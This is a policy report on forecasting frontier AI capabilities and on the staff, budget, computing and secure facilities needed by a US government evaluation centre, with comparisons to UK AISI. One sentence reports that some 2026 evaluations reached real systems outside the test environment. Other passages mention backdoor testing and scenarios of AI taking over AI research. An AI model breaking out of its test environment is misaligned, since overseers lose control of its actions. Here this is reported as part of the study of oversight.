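In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The reason lies in how it calculates a horizon. METR gives a model tasks of many lengths and assumes that its chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

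p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. To locate h, evaluators need enough tasks on both sides of it, including long ones that the model usually fails. METR's suite had about 230 tasks, of which only 31 would take a person eight hours or more and none over 30 hours. METR had timed people on just five of those 31 and estimated the rest. For a model whose true horizon is 25 hours, almost every task is shorter than the horizon, and the result depends mostly on a handful of tasks and the assumed shape of the curve.

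METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) recalculates the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 with its failures on tasks under 15 minutes changed to successes. Although this change only improved the model's record, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the formula could now fit a steeper curve. Leaving out the public tasks cut the original estimate to about 7 hours, mainly because the model had done very well on a few of them. In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting method, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

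All three one-year forecasts in the table are above 16 hours. An agency that had published any of them in January 2026 could not have used the same suite to check it. A suite with longer tasks would be expensive to build. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that getting two human timings for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks.

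METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that call for judgment. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

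### From benchmarks to real work

The main danger in extrapolating a benchmark is that officials will read the result as a forecast for work in general. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and says the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

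OpenAI's internal data suggest how large the gap between performance on test tasks and on real work can be. Its *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 estimates that its agents (models that work through a task in many steps with software tools) completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The agents' 50% horizon on this work, meaning the task length at which they succeed half the time, was therefore probably no more than about three hours. At the time, METR could no longer reliably measure the best models on its own tasks because the models' horizons were too long. The OpenAI and METR results cover different models and define success differently, but those differences seem unlikely to explain all of the gap.

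Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes from such data that extrapolations of METR's chart dramatically overestimate what AI can do in real research, and that the error is growing. He seems right that the extrapolations are too high, but his claim that the error is growing depends on his use of an 80% success rate. In March, OpenAI's agents had succeeded on 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they were doing better than that on tasks twice as long. If the mix of tasks stayed similar, the length of task they could complete at this low success rate had more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's long-run trend. Reliability may be improving more slowly than the ability to succeed sometimes. A government worried about hackers, who can retry after a failure, should care about occasional success, while one planning to automate benefit claims needs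 the 80% figure or a stricter one.

### Tracking computing power and spending

A forecaster can also track the inputs that Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to watch, such as chips sold, data centres under construction and money raised. These inputs give early notice because a large data centre takes a long time to build, but forecasts based on them fail when the relationship between inputs and capabilities changes.

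AI development seems to have sped up at Anthropic. METR staff worked with the company's internal data from August to October 2026 for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, so an agency that counted only chips would have missed the change. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research, but considered that share very uncertain.

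OpenAI has proposed perplexity, a measure that lies between inputs and capabilities. It describes how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen, and OpenAI would report it for the base model, before the later training that turns the model into a useful assistant. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the company's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Most of the progress in those years came from later training, which base-model perplexity does not capture. Developers also split text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. Even with an accurate forecast of perplexity, officials would still have to guess which abilities appear at which score.

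### Expert panels, platforms and scenarios

Experts can consider factors that trend lines leave out, such as a new training method or a shortage of electricity. A panel usually asks each member for a probability or a range and reports the median. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, repeatedly surveys a panel of AI experts. The panel forecast a score of 14% for 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, but GPT-5.2 reached 33%. FRI has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

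Experts have also overestimated AI progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls seeing reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. METR's estimate for GPT-5 that month was a little over two hours. A government that raised its experts' forecasts after each underestimate would therefore have overshot in 2025. For 2026, according to Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times, and METR's figure of about two came as a surprise. Even on a large panel, experts read the same papers and know the same people, so their errors tend to be in the same direction.

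A forecasting platform lets anyone answer its questions. Participants update their probabilities as news arrives, and the platform combines them, often giving more weight to people with good records. This works best for questions that have many participants and a clear answer within a year or two, but questions about AI often have neither. Organisers tend to ask about benchmark scores because the answers are clear, so even accurate forecasts may not tell officials anything they need to know. Participants also have only public information, so if a developer is holding back its best model, they can only guess at what it can do.

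A scenario is a detailed story about how events could unfold. The best known, *AI 2027* by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, describes AI systems taking over AI research. Planners can use a scenario to discover that two agencies each expect the other to act, which they could not learn from a probability alone. But adding detail makes a scenario more persuasive and less likely. If a scenario has five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, the chance that it happens as written is only 33%.

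It is also hard to tell afterwards whether a scenario was right. In November 2026, Zvi judged that the acceleration at Anthropic was several months ahead of *AI 2027*, while Naam judged that AI's progress on real research tasks was far behind it. They were comparing different parts of the scenario, Zvi the speed of AI research and Naam the length of tasks that AI can complete.

### Scoring forecasts

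For a yes-or-no question, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score,

(p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose two analysts each forecast four events:

| Did it happen? | Analyst A | Score | Analyst B | Score |
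|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 100% | 0.00 |
| No | 30% | 0.09 | 0% | 0.00 |
| Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 10% | 0.81 |
| No | 10% | 0.01 | 0% | 0.00 |
| Average | | 0.075 | | 0.20 |

Analyst B was closer on three of the four events but still did much worse overall, because a confident mistake adds heavily to the score. If an analyst believes that an event has probability q but reports p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. Analysts therefore do better on average by reporting what they believe than by exaggerating to get a minister's attention.

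The Brier score is much less helpful for rare disasters. If one of 100 possible attacks happens, an analyst who gave each a 1% chance would score 0.0099, and one who gave each a 0% chance would score 0.0100. The scores are almost identical, although the second analyst had told officials that the attack was impossible. A unit that forecasts catastrophes therefore needs to build its record on more frequent events that lead up to them, such as a model finishing a particular cyber range.

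FRI's LiveCodeBench forecast was a number rather than a probability, so the Brier score does not apply to it directly. It would apply if the panel also gave a probability that the result would exceed a threshold. If its members had put the chance of a score above 30% at one in ten, the actual result, which was above 30%, would have given them a Brier score of 0.81. Before relying on a panel, officials should see how it scored on dozens of questions and how well a plain extrapolation would have done on the same ones. If an expensive panel cannot beat the formula above, it is not worth convening to make these forecasts.

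### Fast and slow forecasts

Forecasts for the most powerful AI differ by more than two decades, partly because they concern different events. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that matches people at most intellectual work. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI ever faster. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collected some of the fastest forecasts, including those of Kokotajlo and METR's Ajeya Cotra. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is at the slow end. The survey covered experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) in April and May 2026.

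| Forecaster | Event | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | 2027 | None stated |
| Cotra | Extreme superintelligence | Within a year | A "naive" reading of some of the evidence |
| *METR time horizons now 10x year* | AGI | Median of three years, from early 2026 | Based on the growth rate at the time |
| FRI's superforecasters | AGI | Median of 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
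| FRI's experts | AGI | Median of 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |

FRI counts a system as AGI only if it is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. An AI that could do all of a laboratory's programming but was worse than good lawyers at legal work would not count. The experts' median date of 2050 is also conditional on their panel agreeing that AGI exists before 2100. Their median probability of that was 80%, so the forecast implies very roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

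Different definitions don't fully explain the gap between the forecasts, since an intelligence explosion in 2027 would probably meet FRI's definition long before 2050. Forecasters mainly disagree about whether progress on checkable tasks will carry over to research judgment and then to everything else. METR's assessment of Anthropic somewhat favors the faster forecasts, because METR found that AI was already speeding up AI research, and FRI's survey came before that finding. But METR measured only well-defined tasks, and its November results on judgment give some support to the slower forecasts.

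Forecasts of rapid AI progress also vary in how easily they can be scored. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, said there was a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of the overthrow of the government. He gave a date and an event but no numerical probability, so officials could not use the outcome to judge how much to trust his next forecast. Mother Jones notes that predicting a government overthrow by May remains an outlier even among people who fear such risks.

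### What a government unit could add

A government could improve on all of this mainly by using information that outsiders do not have. Public models lag behind the most capable ones because developers use new models internally before releasing them. Anthropic's system card for its model Haiku 5.5 reported a 1.7-fold acceleration. According to Infobae, METR's corresponding figure was 1.9 because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. A government unit with regular access to such data could notice a change in pace months before the public did.

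Access would not remove the uncertainty, since researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of what they saw. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence. METR saw nothing that would clearly stop progress over the following 12 months, but it said that it had little confidence in this conclusion and that its understanding of possible obstacles had changed several times during the review.

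Anthropic redacted most of the evidence in the review that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so the public has to rely on METR's judgment. A government might handle this better, because an official with a security clearance could read the unredacted version. That would help decision-makers, but it would not help outsiders check the reasoning. Publishing the forecasts and their scores while keeping the data secret would partly address this. OpenAI argues that laboratories should have to track and publicly report indicators of AI speeding up its own development, which would give a forecasting unit regular data instead of one-off reviews.

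In its 2025 recommendations for the administration's AI Action Plan, IFP proposed that the Center should use unreleased model weights, research insights and foreign chip specifications to predict effects on national security, and report regularly to the officials responsible. It later added that the Center should work with the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to analyse how other countries use AI. IFP also wants the Center to help decide what intelligence to collect on foreign projects. Chip-sales records from BIS would help the Center estimate how much computing power a foreign developer has, and intelligence officers might learn that the developer has begun a large training run. Neither source alone would show how good the resulting model will be, but combining them could narrow the range of estimates.

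A government also knows which decisions it will soon have to make. Users of a public forecasting platform might ask when an AI will pass some benchmark, but an export official would rather know whether a Chinese developer will match a particular American model at hacking before a proposed licence expires. Only someone who works with that official is likely to write the question that way.

### Existing public efforts

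RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, runs the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The initiative hosts a public platform where volunteers forecast policy questions, some about AI, and publishes their combined probabilities. Officials can consult this record of forecasts, which are scored for accuracy, for free, but the volunteers have no confidential data from developers.

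UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compiled results from its tests since 2023. In a 2026 study of autonomous hacking, the institute calculated that time horizons at an 80% success rate were doubling about every four months on METR's tasks. These trends measure past progress, and readers have to make their own forecasts from them. They have an important advantage over most published trends because the same institute ran many of the tests and knows how it elicited each model.

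The US defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must analyse the likely path of AI systems more advanced than today's, including AGI, assess what adversaries are doing, and draft a policy for evaluating and adopting such systems. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027. Its mandate covers the military's needs, so a bank regulator or an export official would still have to get forecasts elsewhere.

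### A usable warning

A forecast is a usable warning if it specifies an event, a probability, a date and the action it triggers. Officials can decide in advance how high the probability must be to trigger the action. If preparing costs C and would prevent a loss of L if the event happens, preparing is worthwhile once the probability exceeds C/L. Suppose preparing electricity companies for a new kind of attack would cost $5 million and would prevent $50 million in damage if the attack happened. The threshold is then 10%, so officials should act on a forecast of 30% even though the attack will probably not happen.

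Such a warning, with invented numbers, might read: "There is a 30% chance that by 30 June 2027 a model with downloadable weights will complete UK AISI's Zero Energy range in at least 3 of 10 attempts, with 100 million tokens per attempt. This is above the agreed threshold of 10%, so CISA will give electricity companies a list of weaknesses to fix within 60 days." The testers can later determine whether the event occurred, and the analysts can score the 30% forecast, but CISA can act before either happens.

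## What staff, computing and security would a unit need, and what would it cost?

A government unit that tested frontier models thoroughly and forecast their capabilities would probably need 150 to 200 people, several million dollars of computing a year, and access to a facility secure enough for classified work. In May 2026 IFP estimated that a limited version of the Center would cost $26 million a year, and that one equipped for all its tasks under the AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 AI strategy, would cost $84 million. The larger figure is reasonable for staff and present-day computing, but it does not appear to cover building a facility where the government could safely keep a copy of a developer's model. That could cost more than the unit's annual budget.

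### The people and what they produce

Evaluation and forecasting call for several kinds of specialist:

| Role | What they produce |
|---|---|
| Evaluation engineers | Tasks, simulated networks, scoring programs, and the set-ups in which a model performs best |
| Cyber specialists | Realistic attack tests, and a judgment on whether a success would matter against a real target |
| Biology and chemistry specialists | Tests based on the actual steps of making a weapon, and advice on what must stay secret |
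| Statisticians | The number of runs a test needs, and the uncertainty in its result |
| Forecasters | Dated probabilities, and a record of how earlier ones scored |
| Security and computing staff | Isolated networks, protected model weights, and logs of who used them |
| Liaison staff | Access agreements with developers, and briefings that answer officials' questions |

One person can rarely fill two of these roles. A biologist may know which laboratory step most beginners get wrong but not how to write a scoring program, and an engineer working alone may write a test that measures only textbook knowledge.

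In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, NIST, the Center's parent agency, asks for 34 new posts, all for the Center. They include 14 scientists and engineers for AI research and evaluation, two senior specialists in offensive hacking, two data scientists and two physical scientists. Most of the rest are in computing, management and support.

None of the job titles mentions biology, statistics or forecasting. The submission cites chemical and biological threats as one reason for the increase, so the Center may be relying on biologists it already has or on other departments. IFP expects the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security to help develop tests for these threats. The request also covers assessments of AI progress in the United States and abroad, but no post is clearly for someone who would estimate the probability of future developments.

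A more ambitious plan, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, calls for 80 to 150 technical staff. It would put 25% to 35% of all employees into security operations, which include attacking models to find weaknesses and judging how criminals or states could misuse them.

### How IFP reaches $84 million

IFP took the Center's tasks from the AI Action Plan and the Commerce Secretary's announcement of June 2025, and grouped them into four workstreams. It estimated the staff needed for each by speaking to members of leading evaluation organisations and comparing its figures with those of UK AISI and similar bodies. It assumed a salary of $195,200 and multiplied it by 1.8 to cover benefits and running costs, which gives about $350,000 per employee. The multiplier comes from NIST's ratio of internal operating costs to salaries.

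| Workstream | Annual cost | Staff, if all of it is personnel |
|---|---|---|
| Bring AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitor AI and run evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Distribute findings, shape international standards and coordinate with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Total | $52.0 million | 149 |

The staff figures are calculated from the costs and rounded. The remaining $32 million comes from support staff and three allowances. IFP adds leaders, operations staff and people who brief officials, at a ratio of one for every six to ten technical employees. It then adds 10% for other overhead, and on top of that sum another 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. If P is the cost of all personnel, the total is therefore

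P × 1.10 × (1 + 0.10 + 0.08) = 1.298P.

The four workstreams would cost $67.5 million by this formula. Adding 15 to 25 support staff raises the total to between $74 million and $79 million, which is $5 million to $10 million short of $84 million. To reach that figure, the unit would need about 185 employees, 36 of them in support.

IFP may have applied its ratio to each support team separately. For example, hiring one operations employee for every six technical staff and one manager for every ten would add about 40 people and bring the total to $85.5 million. The method is unclear from IFP's main text, and the full breakdown is in a separate spreadsheet. The discrepancy is smaller than the uncertainty about how many people the work requires.

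If the total is $84 million, the allowances are about $6.5 million for overhead, $7.1 million for contracts and grants, and $5.7 million for computing. The overhead allowance may count some costs twice, because the multiplier of 1.8 already covers many running costs. IFP acknowledges that using one salary for everyone overstates the pay of administrators and understates that of senior technical staff.

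The same formula gives the $26 million centre about 57 employees and $1.8 million for computing. That centre would run its core tests on new American and foreign models, checking them for dangerous hacking and weapons skills, Chinese propaganda, and backdoors. The equipped centre would test more models more often. It could also help set up a network through which banks and utilities would report AI-enabled attacks and warn one another.

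In its budget request, NIST asks for $16.1 million on top of an $11 million base. It expects the 34 new posts to provide 25 staff-years of work in the first year, because some will be vacant for part of it. The increase therefore comes to about $640,000 per staff-year, compared with roughly $450,000 in IFP's equipped centre. NIST would pay lower salaries, averaging about $146,000, but pay and benefits make up less than a third of the increase. Much of the rest would go on research contracts, outside services and equipment.

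If the 185 employees IFP proposes each cost as much as NIST's, the unit would need about $119 million a year. That figure is probably too high, since a growing unit buys a lot of equipment in its first year and its contracts need not grow in step with its staff. Still, it suggests that IFP has not inflated its estimate. IFP calls its $84 million estimate a minimum, and its *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* asks for at least that much. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to put the Center into law, expected the need to be closer to $100 million but said that nobody could yet know the exact figure, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

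NIST says that with the increase, the Center would publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 instead of four, and twelve a year from 2029 instead of five. The $27 million total works out to about $3.4 million for each report published in 2027, but this overstates the cost of a report because the money also pays for work that the Center does not publish. The Center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026.

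### Is 8% enough for computing?

The price of running tests should not be a major constraint. UK AISI's figure of roughly $85 for a full run of The Last Ones, its simulated company network, implies that $5.7 million would buy about 67,000 runs. A unit that tested ten models a year on five such ranges, running each model 100 times on each range, would need 5,000 runs. These would cost $425,000, well within the allowance.

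But harder tests take more steps, and testers learn more if they let models work for longer. If each run cost ten times as much, the same programme would cost $4.25 million and use up most of the allowance. If each run cost a hundred times as much, it would cost $42.5 million, or half the whole budget. That is conceivable, because researchers at UK AISI have already raised token limits up to a thousandfold. Falling token prices would offset some of the increase.

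A unit could also run models on its own hardware. The Federation of American Scientists' plan cites an estimate that a government cluster for testing frontier models would need 128 to 512 advanced chips, far fewer than developers use for training. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, running them all year would cost between $3.4 million and $13.5 million. IFP's 8% allowance would pay for about 217 chips at that price and leave nothing for testing models that developers host. The allowance is therefore probably enough for either a large programme of tests at 2026 prices or a small cluster, but not both.

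Setting the computing allowance as a share of payroll seems a poor method, because computing needs depend on the number of models, the length of the tests and the number of runs. A unit's computing bill could multiply without any new hires when a new model needs several days to finish a task. It would be better to budget for a planned set of tests and keep a reserve for unexpected releases.

People are often the more expensive part of a test. Timing people on 50 longer METR tasks could easily cost more than $1 million, at least a seventh of IFP's allowance for contracts and grants. Writing the tasks would cost extra.

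### How long a test lasts

IFP assumes that evaluation suites can run for "many years" before they need major updates. If so, the Center could assign many engineers to build tests at first and later move them to other work, such as running the tests.

For tests of the best models, events in 2026 contradict this. A model first finished The Last Ones in the spring, and by the summer the range was nearly saturated. By December, models had beaten even UK AISI's hardest range. The task suite that METR enlarged in January was too short for the best models by May. A demanding test of hacking or programming now seems to be useful at the frontier for a year at most, and sometimes only a few months.

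Older tests keep some of their value. Kimi K3 usually failed to finish The Last Ones, so evaluators could still use the range to measure how far an open-weight model lagged behind. Questions about censorship or propaganda do not become too easy as models improve, although a developer can train a model to give acceptable answers to known questions. The software that runs tests and records transcripts can also be reused when the tasks change.

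The hardest tests are useful only for a short time, which affects the budget more in later years than in the first. IFP's largest workstream funds about 70 people to develop evaluations and standards, and many of them would have to keep building tests indefinitely. IFP does not say how many it expected to move to other work. If its plan depended on moving half of them, the unit would eventually be about 35 people short, and filling those positions would cost another $16 million a year, including all allowances.

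### Pay and hiring

IFP's model used the top 2025 salary for Washington on the general schedule, the pay scale that covers most professional civil servants. The 2026 table from OPM, the government's personnel office, caps the highest grade at $197,200, which employees reach at the sixth of ten steps. NIST budgeted much less for each new scientist, either $143,913 or $169,279, which are the starting rates of the two highest grades.

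NIST can exceed the general schedule pay cap by using special authorities for senior scientific posts and for jobs outside the normal civil service rules, and IFP expects it to do so for team leaders. These authorities probably allow only modestly higher pay. The government's senior executives have a separate pay scale, which tops out at $228,000 in 2026, only 16% above the general schedule cap (Federal Register, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told a House hearing that the people who can test models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted the Center to recruit them for "tours of duty", limited periods in government between other jobs.

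Tours would bring in people who had recently worked on frontier models, and their knowledge goes out of date quickly. The hiring rules make this harder than it sounds. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) examines three routes for bringing in outside experts:

| Route | Advantage | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | The government and the home institution can share the cost | Excludes for-profit companies |
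| Expert or consultant appointment | Open to people from private companies | They may not do work that regular employees already do |
| Schedule A appointment | Allows a wider range of work | No cost-sharing, so recruits may face a large pay cut |

Under the Act, a university can therefore lend the Center a computer scientist, but OpenAI and Anthropic cannot lend it an engineer. A consultant from either company might be able to advise on a test but not join the team that normally runs it.

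Even these routes routinely take three to six months. A Secret clearance then typically takes several more months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence can take six months to over a year. Someone on a two-year tour could spend half of it unable to read the classified results. Only US citizens can obtain these clearances, which excludes many AI researchers who work in the United States.

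Employees of AI companies also tend to hold shares or options. An evaluator whose savings depend on OpenAI's value has a financial interest in the results of testing an OpenAI model or a competitor's, so conflict-of-interest rules may require her to sell. Few people will want to do that for a few months of public service. Restrictions on former officials could also interfere with their next job long after a short appointment ends.

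Turnover would add to the workload. If half of a 185-person unit served two-year tours, it would have to replace about 46 people every year. The Institute for Law & AI found that government hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to judge candidates for these jobs quickly, so the unit would need recruiters who understand the field. Permanent staff should maintain the tests and keep the forecasting records, because comparisons over time are of little use if nobody remembers how the earlier results were produced.

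Congress could reduce the delays by creating a reserve of experts who already have clearances and train together, as the Institute for Law & AI recommends. The government could call them up within days. Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, also proposes a part-time reserve, along with a special hiring authority for highly qualified AI experts. A reserve would help most in an emergency, but it would not provide the staff to build next year's tests.

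Outside organisations could do some of that routine work. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*, the Center was already recruiting in December 2025 through guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profits, as well as ordinary federal hiring. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new federally funded research centre for the Commerce Department. Such centres work for the government but employ their own staff, which generally gives them more freedom over pay. Commerce would still need enough experts of its own to set the research questions and recognise poor answers.

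### Secure facilities and containment

Some tests need protection because their questions are dangerous. For example, a test of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon contains information that could help someone design one. The testers therefore need security clearances, approved rooms and computers that can hold classified data. They cannot send the questions to a developer's ordinary servers, so the model has to run inside a classified system.

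For most unclassified tests, the developer can keep the model on its own computers and give testers access through an interface, even to a version without safeguards. Testers need the weights for some work, such as examining a model's internals for a backdoor or training it further to see what a thief could turn it into. A government that holds the weights becomes a target for theft, and a thief who copied them could run the model without any of the developer's protections.

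The Federation of American Scientists' plan calls for a core facility that meets Security Level 5, the highest level in RAND's scheme for protecting model weights. The facility would be air-gapped (not connected to outside networks), and its designers would have to assume that a hostile state was trying to get in. The plan cites the consultancy Gladstone AI's view that no existing data centre or AI laboratory is secure enough, so the government would have to pay for new research as well as construction. This makes any cost estimate uncertain.

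Under the plan, the whole unit would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up, plus $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Spread over five years, the set-up cost alone would be $31 million to $55 million a year. Adding that to IFP's budget would bring the total to between $115 million and $139 million a year. Construction would begin only 12 to 18 months after the project started, so the building would come too late for the next few generations of models.

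The plan recommends that, in the meantime, the Center use classified computers at the Department of Energy's laboratories. It would also use the laboratories' machines permanently for less sensitive tests. Starting there seems sensible, because the Center could learn which tests require it to hold the weights before anyone builds a facility for them. But the facility would take a long time to build, which is a reason to start designing it anyway. If a developer offered its weights during an emergency and the government had nowhere safe to store them, the government would have to refuse them or accept a serious risk of theft.

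Some evaluations in 2026 reached real systems outside the test environment, so a unit also has to pay for containment, including isolated networks, monitoring, and staff who can stop a run at any hour. IFP's cost model has no separate line for containment or a secure building. The overhead allowance of about $6.5 million might cover the monitoring, but it would pay for little construction.

### How UK AISI compares

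UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, or about $86 million at roughly $1.30 to the pound. That is almost the same as IFP's estimate for an equipped Center, but IFP used UK AISI as one of its comparisons, so the match does not independently confirm the estimate. UK AISI does show that a government can run a unit of this size.

Published comparisons of the two institutes differ because they use different figures for the Center. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts UK AISI's funding at "almost six times" the Center's and its staff at more than three times the Center's. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News puts the Center's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's.

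| Figure for the Center | What it includes | UK AISI's $86 million as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| About $15 million | The $10 million appropriation for fiscal year 2026, plus half of a $10 million loan covering two years | 5.7 |
| $10 million | The appropriation alone | 8.6 |

The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to government technology. The smaller multiple better indicates what each institute could spend in 2026. The larger one is more relevant to deciding how much permanent funding the Center needs, because the loan was temporary.

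Neither multiple includes UK AISI's advantage in computing. The institute has priority access to over £1.5 billion of national computing facilities, which it lists separately from its annual funding. It shares these machines with other researchers, so the sum is not a yearly subsidy, but an American unit with the same budget and no such access would have to pay for more of its computing. The UK government has also said it will guarantee the institute dedicated computing. The Center could use the Department of Energy's supercomputers in a similar way if it had a firm right to them, since a promise of spare capacity is of little use when a developer plans to release a model in a week.

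Transformer also notes that OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's account of its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found but none that the Center found. UK AISI's larger staff probably explains part of the difference. The Center may also have reported problems privately, so the lists are weak evidence of how well its testers perform.

IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on evaluation if it devoted the same share of its government budget to it as Britain does. This figure is a poor guide to what the Center needs, because testing a model for hacking ability takes the same number of engineers and runs in either country, whatever the size of the government. An American unit might have more officials to brief and more classified systems to work with, but that would hardly make it ten times as expensive.

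## What does NIST already do, and what could it take on?

Through the Center, NIST tests frontier models from consenting American developers, assesses Chinese models, and writes guidance on how others should test AI and handle accidents. With more money, it could test open and foreign models continuously, forecast capabilities, and supply methods that other evaluators could use to check their work. But NIST cannot make a developer cooperate, and other officials decide what to do with its findings.

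### The testing agreements

The Center made its first agreements in 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. In May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit the AI Action Plan and the Commerce Secretary's instructions. Cybersecurity Dive called the expansion a significant reversal for the Trump administration, which had scrapped AI security reviews that it considered too burdensome.

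Under the agreements, the Center can test models before and after release and do research with the developers. Tests after release matter because people keep finding prompts and tools that improve a model's performance.

The Center convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which includes experts from other agencies. They may join evaluations and regularly give feedback, according to NIST. This fills some gaps in the Center's own expertise. For example, a weapons scientist at the Department of Energy can judge whether a model's answer is dangerous when a computer scientist at NIST could not.

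The Center's total of more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 is hard to interpret because NIST did not explain what it counts as an evaluation. A two-day check of a minor update and a month-long study of a new frontier model might each count as one.

The Center also works with organisations that do not build frontier models. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) mentions two partnerships from March 2026. The Center is working with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, on how to evaluate AI systems, and with OpenMined, a non-profit, on how to evaluate AI while keeping data confidential.

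### What a developer can refuse

The main benefit of an agreement is probably speed. If both sides settle the terms in advance, testing can start when a new model is ready. Without an agreement, lawyers might still be negotiating when the developer releases the model.

Because cooperation is voluntary, a developer can decline to submit a model, submit it too late for a thorough test, or submit it with its safeguards still on. NIST says developers "frequently" provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so presumably they sometimes do not. A developer can also withhold the weights, the model's written reasoning or the results of its own tests. It can release the model before the Center has finished testing, or after the Center has found a serious problem. A developer may promise more cooperation in an individual agreement, but the Center has no power to enforce it.

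Companies have reasons to cooperate with voluntary government testing. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, wrote that companies could not conduct evaluations tied to national security on their own. For example, a developer that wants to know whether its model can help design a nuclear weapon needs help from people with access to classified weapons information. In May 2026 the White House was also considering mandatory reviews of new models, and a company's refusal to take a voluntary test would have strengthened the case for them. These incentives are weakest when a developer expects a bad result, even though the government most needs to test those models.

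Outsiders know little about what the tests cover. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, argued that the Center should publish what it tests for, because "capability assessments are only as good as the threat models behind them." This seems reasonable, since the Center could name the threats, such as a novice making a nerve agent, without publishing questions that developers could train their models to answer.

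### Tests that developers cannot see

Other parts of NIST also test AI. In July, NIST (2026) launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a testbed in its Technology Test and Evaluation Division. An organisation with a suitable dataset submits it along with a task. Developers submit models, and NIST scores them all on the same data with the same measure. The data is withheld from the developers, so memorised answers cannot raise a model's score.

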